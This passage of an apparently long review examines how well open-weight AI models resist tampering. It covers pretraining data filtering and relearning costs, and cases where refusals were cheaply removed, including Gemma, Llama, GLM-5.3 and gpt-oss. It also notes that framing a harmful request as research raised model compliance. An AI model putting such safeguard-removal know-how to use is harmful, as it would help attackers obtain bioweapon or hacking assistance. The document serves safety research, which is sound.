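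The researchers also measured how much related knowledge helps a filtered model gain the capability. They fine-tuned a filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead, so the permitted data did not fully replace what the filter had removed.

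Protein models differ from language models in ways that make this result less surprising. Public databases hold most known viral sequences, so an attacker can easily get the withheld data. There is little reason to expect the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hope for with language models, which is that an attacker would struggle to assemble good training texts. Biological models are also smaller than leading language models, so people can retrain them with less equipment.

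On the other hand, proteins are easier to filter than text because databases record which organism each one comes from. The researchers could select viral proteins by label, without a classifier to judge meaning. Missed viral proteins are therefore unlikely to explain the quick recovery. A model that had seen almost none of this material could still learn it for less than $80.

The protein and language results are close in computing cost, since reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, but they differ in how hard the data is to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the model did worse on those families and about as well as before on the rest. This is encouraging for data controls because it suggests that data on one family is a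 poor substitute for data on another.

These results are all prediction scores. The researchers did not test whether any of the models could help someone cause harm, and no established benchmark relates prediction scores to that ability.

### What prevention costs a developer

Filters miss some target documents and remove some harmless ones. The document filter in DETER caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. A looser filter keeps more useful text but misses more of the target. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that even a small share of missed Spanish text quickly made filtering less effective. DETER adds a further risk because it trains the model against any harmless document that its classifier wrongly selects for suppression.

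Some useful knowledge is lost even when the labels are correct. In the experiments on removing medical knowledge, both token filtering and DETER also reduced the model's knowledge of biology, because the two subjects overlap. A hospital or vaccine laboratory may need the knowledge that the filter removes. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more successful experiment at Anthropic with a narrower target, harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing this material reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to chance, while the model kept its beneficial abilities.

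The biggest practical drawback is that a developer has to decide what to exclude before pretraining starts. If someone recognises a danger later, excluding it may require another full run. Distillation into fresh weights is another way to start again, and takes somewhat less compute. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to avoid retraining for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. It adapts selective gradient masking to a finished model by training only designated experts on hazardous text, so that the developer can remove them. Knowledge already in the other experts is supposed to decay as general training continues. But the method freezes the weights that all tokens share, so any hazardous knowledge in those weights remains, and the earlier sections give little reason to trust that unused knowledge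 disappears.

Nobody has published a careful relearning test of these methods on a language model close in size to the leading ones. *Deep Ignorance* stopped at 6.9 billion weights, DETER at about one billion and selective gradient masking at 254 million. The trends in these smaller models don't settle what would happen in larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover the capability with a smaller share of their pretraining compute, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens needed grows with size. Some of this disagreement comes from measuring retraining as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, so the same attack became a smaller share of the total, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same number of tokens. In both the protein models and DETER, the absolute amount of retraining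 increased with size, but each pretraining step is also more expensive for the developer of a larger model.

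## What happened to the safeguards on released open-weight models

The main safeguard on most released open-weight language models is refusal training, which leaves the harmful ability in the weights. Removing the refusals makes that ability available immediately. Relearning resistance concerns a different task, which is restoring or adding an ability that the model lacks. Nearly all the evidence from released models concerns refusals, although news reports tend to describe both tasks as stripping a model's safeguards.

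### Removing refusals

Removing refusals was already cheap in 2023. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from Tech Against Terrorism, describes two early results. In one, a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning on ten examples removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model that its developer served online. In the other, fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion weights on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut its refusal rate to about 1%.

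Removing the safeguards on released open-weight models is no harder now. *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice removed the safeguards of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes. Both models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal credit card data. This shows that the models had stopped refusing, but not that their answers would have worked.

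In August 2026 the press reported on TamperBench, the international study described earlier, in which Hossain and colleagues undid the refusals of all 21 models they tested. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* announced the result, but "leading" is an overstatement, since none of the 21 had more than eight billion weights. The researchers also ran a few attacks on larger models, which were no more resistant. After training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on their harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion weights.

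Answers score higher on the scale if they are specific and convincing as well as compliant, so a high score requires some ability. Hossain and colleagues also limited how much general ability a model could lose. Without that limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored only 18% on a general exam, down from 59%. A model that impaired no longer refuses, but it is probably not much help to an attacker.

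Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on the same scale after such fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks.

People can download models whose safeguards someone else has already removed. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" that mark this kind of modification (Stokel-Walker, "Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models", in the newsletter *Transformer*, November 11, 2026). In early October, the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the version's maker had marketed it for offensive hacking, but many similar models stayed up.

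The count is only a rough guide, because uploaders choose the tags and the same modified model can appear in several repackaged copies. A tag also doesn't guarantee that the removal worked completely. The maker of another modified GLM-5.3 says the model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier survey, examined 8,608 repositories on the same site and found a growing number of such models. Comparing that figure with the 6,500 would not give a growth rate, because it is the number of repositories examined.

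GLM-5.3 matters more than most of these models because it is good at hacking. Anthropic's researchers tested it in isolated environments, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the results. In 50 of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (working attack code) for a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56.

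Z.ai's safeguards did little to hold back GLM-5.3's hacking ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Stokel-Walker reports that, with the safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in the comparison. However, a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 highly at hacking in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier.

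Refusals are an incomplete safeguard even when nobody has modified the weights. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses, of which 57% were full refusals. Presenting the same request as research instead of as a plan to cause harm raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

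### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The test used the larger of the two versions, gpt-oss-120b, and assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

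This test is unusually useful because the researchers treated refusals and ability separately. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero. With a little tuning, it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it worked on problems from security competitions.

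The table shows how the resulting model compared with others on OpenAI's four biology tests. o3 was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and the researchers used a version of it that did not refuse:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
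| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better, as it was before the extra training |

On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It fell short of o3 on hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

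Two of the biology tests show the difference between a withheld ability and a missing one. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused, but after the extra training it did better than human experts. Most of what it needed was presumably already in the weights, although Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their tests partly to real improvement. The model still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers knew this was its weakest point and built training data specifically for it.

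A multiple-choice score would not have shown this gap. In the SpecDef experiments described earlier, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions after only 193 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker can apparently teach a model to pass an exam on a subject far more easily than to do practical work in it.

The result does not show that gpt-oss resists relearning, because a model can also improve slowly when its developer has already brought out most of what it can do. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score, so Wallace and colleagues expected further reinforcement learning to bring only targeted gains. To measure resistance, OpenAI would have had to suppress an ability and then measure how much training it took to restore it.

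The comparison with other open models is biased against gpt-oss, since nobody gave those models the same malicious training. This somewhat strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to existing risks. The comparison with o3 is less informative today because it put an upper limit on the danger of one model in 2025, and open models have advanced considerably since then, as GLM-5.3 shows.

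OpenAI had also filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving had no substantial effect. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut.

This is unsurprising, because a model can learn a fact from any one of several documents. If five documents contain a fact and each has a 50% chance of staying in the data, at least one will remain 97% of the time. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly every document they flagged, so this result is not evidence against them.

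Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result may also mean attackers could not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is possible, but it depends on the text. More ordinary biology text would probably add little, while the material OpenAI filtered out might add more. They did not report a test that separates the effects of the two.

### Adding an ability to an existing model

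GLM-5.3 is also an example of a developer adding an ability after pretraining. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai improved the model's coding and its work as an agent solely by fine-tuning the previous model, GLM-5.2. This training included practice at finding software vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 4% on a set of 100 hacking tasks, up from zero for GLM-5.2.

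Four per cent of 100 tasks is only four tasks, so luck could account for some of the difference. Still, together with the Chrome result, the difference suggests that fine-tuning can give a model hacking abilities that its predecessor barely had. gpt-oss gained much less in OpenAI's test, perhaps because GLM-5.2 had more room to improve or Z.ai trained it for longer.

Z.ai is a large AI company with its own staff, computers and training tasks, and nobody had tried to stop GLM-5.2 from learning to hack. The case is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do or how a defended model would respond. But it means a low score at release doesn't guarantee safety from an attacker with similar resources.

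### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried to limit the underlying ability. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Reuters). Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

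Refusals had offered little protection on the previous model, Kimi K3. *Guardrails Under Test* recounts a joint British and American government evaluation, which found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. On average, K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. An attacker has few refusals to remove from a model like that, so reducing the ability itself is the more relevant safeguard.

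Removing the material modestly reduced the new model's gain over its predecessor, from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The change looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on the removed material. It may have come from general training in programming and in working through long tasks, which hacking also requires. Removing more material would probably have made the model worse at ordinary programming.

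*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably removed the material only from that later stage, and whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining is still in the weights. An attacker would then have to supply the missing practice, but not the underlying knowledge. That is a weaker safeguard than *Deep Ignorance* aimed for by filtering from the first step of pretraining.

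Maier notes that Moonshot promised to release the weights by November 4. Anyone who downloads them can try to restore the missing points, but no one seems to have published a test of this. In November, Stokel-Walker found someone advertising an "unrestricted" version of the model. The advertisement is about removing restrictions, and there are no scores to show whether the model had become better at hacking.

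Moonshot is well placed to run the test itself because it knows the model scored 90.5% with the cyberattack material included. It could fine-tune the released weights on hacking tasks and count the examples needed to reach that score. Running the same training on Kimi K3 would show how much of the effort goes into learning to hack in general and how much into regaining what was removed. Moonshot would need more than one hacking test, because the model might regain its score on a single test by learning the format.

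### What this says about the laboratory methods

Refusal training leaves a model's abilities in place, whereas methods such as CIR and DETER try to remove them. The frequent removal of refusals is therefore not evidence that those methods fail. The lack of any well-documented case in which an outsider restored a missing ability also does not show that restoring one is hard, because attackers rarely have to try. Most open models still have the ability, and their refusals take little effort to remove.

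The safeguards developers describe for these releases are simpler than most of the laboratory methods. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and also used refusal training, while Moonshot left material out of K3.1 Pro's training data. No major developer appears to have announced a flagship open model protected by CIR, SpecDef or training against simulated attacks, although companies do not publish everything they do. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown in public that it can build refusals attackers cannot remove without destroying the model's abilities.

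The defended weights that outsiders have been able to test come mainly from researchers, and one likely reason is that the defenses damage the model's other abilities. When Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model that its developers had released, its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on a general exam, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A company that competes on benchmark scores is unlikely to accept such a loss.

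Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None reliably withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, tuning the settings of one of them, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored 0.82 or higher. Such a defence might therefore be useful to a developer worried about customers who fine-tune on data containing a little harmful material, even though a determined attacker would defeat it.

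All of these tests concerned refusals. Hossain and colleagues say their software could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, but they did not use it for that.

### What a skilled attacker would still have to spend

Removing a model's refusals has cost from less than $200, for the 70-billion-weight model of 2023, to about $1,200, for GLM-5.3. Almost anyone with the skill to do this can afford it, and someone who downloads a modified copy pays nothing for the removal.

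There is no comparable price for adding an ability that a model lacks. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, and even its own training methods did not bring the model to the level of ability the company was worried about. In *Deep Ignorance*, about $50 of computing reversed the effect of filtering the training data, but the model was far smaller and the texts used to retrain it had already been collected. Practical skills such as troubleshooting an experiment may need training data that nobody has written down.

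It is probably easier to train a model in hacking than in biology, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so no expert has to grade the model's answers. An attacker who wanted to restore K3.1 Pro's missing points would still need suitable practice tasks and people who know how to run reinforcement learning on a very large model.

Larger models also cost more to modify. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Holding them in memory takes about 18 data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each, and fine-tuning needs more. This stops hobbyists from modifying the model, but not a company or a government. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that once a single group with enough hardware offers a modified model as an online service, everyone else can use it without that hardware.
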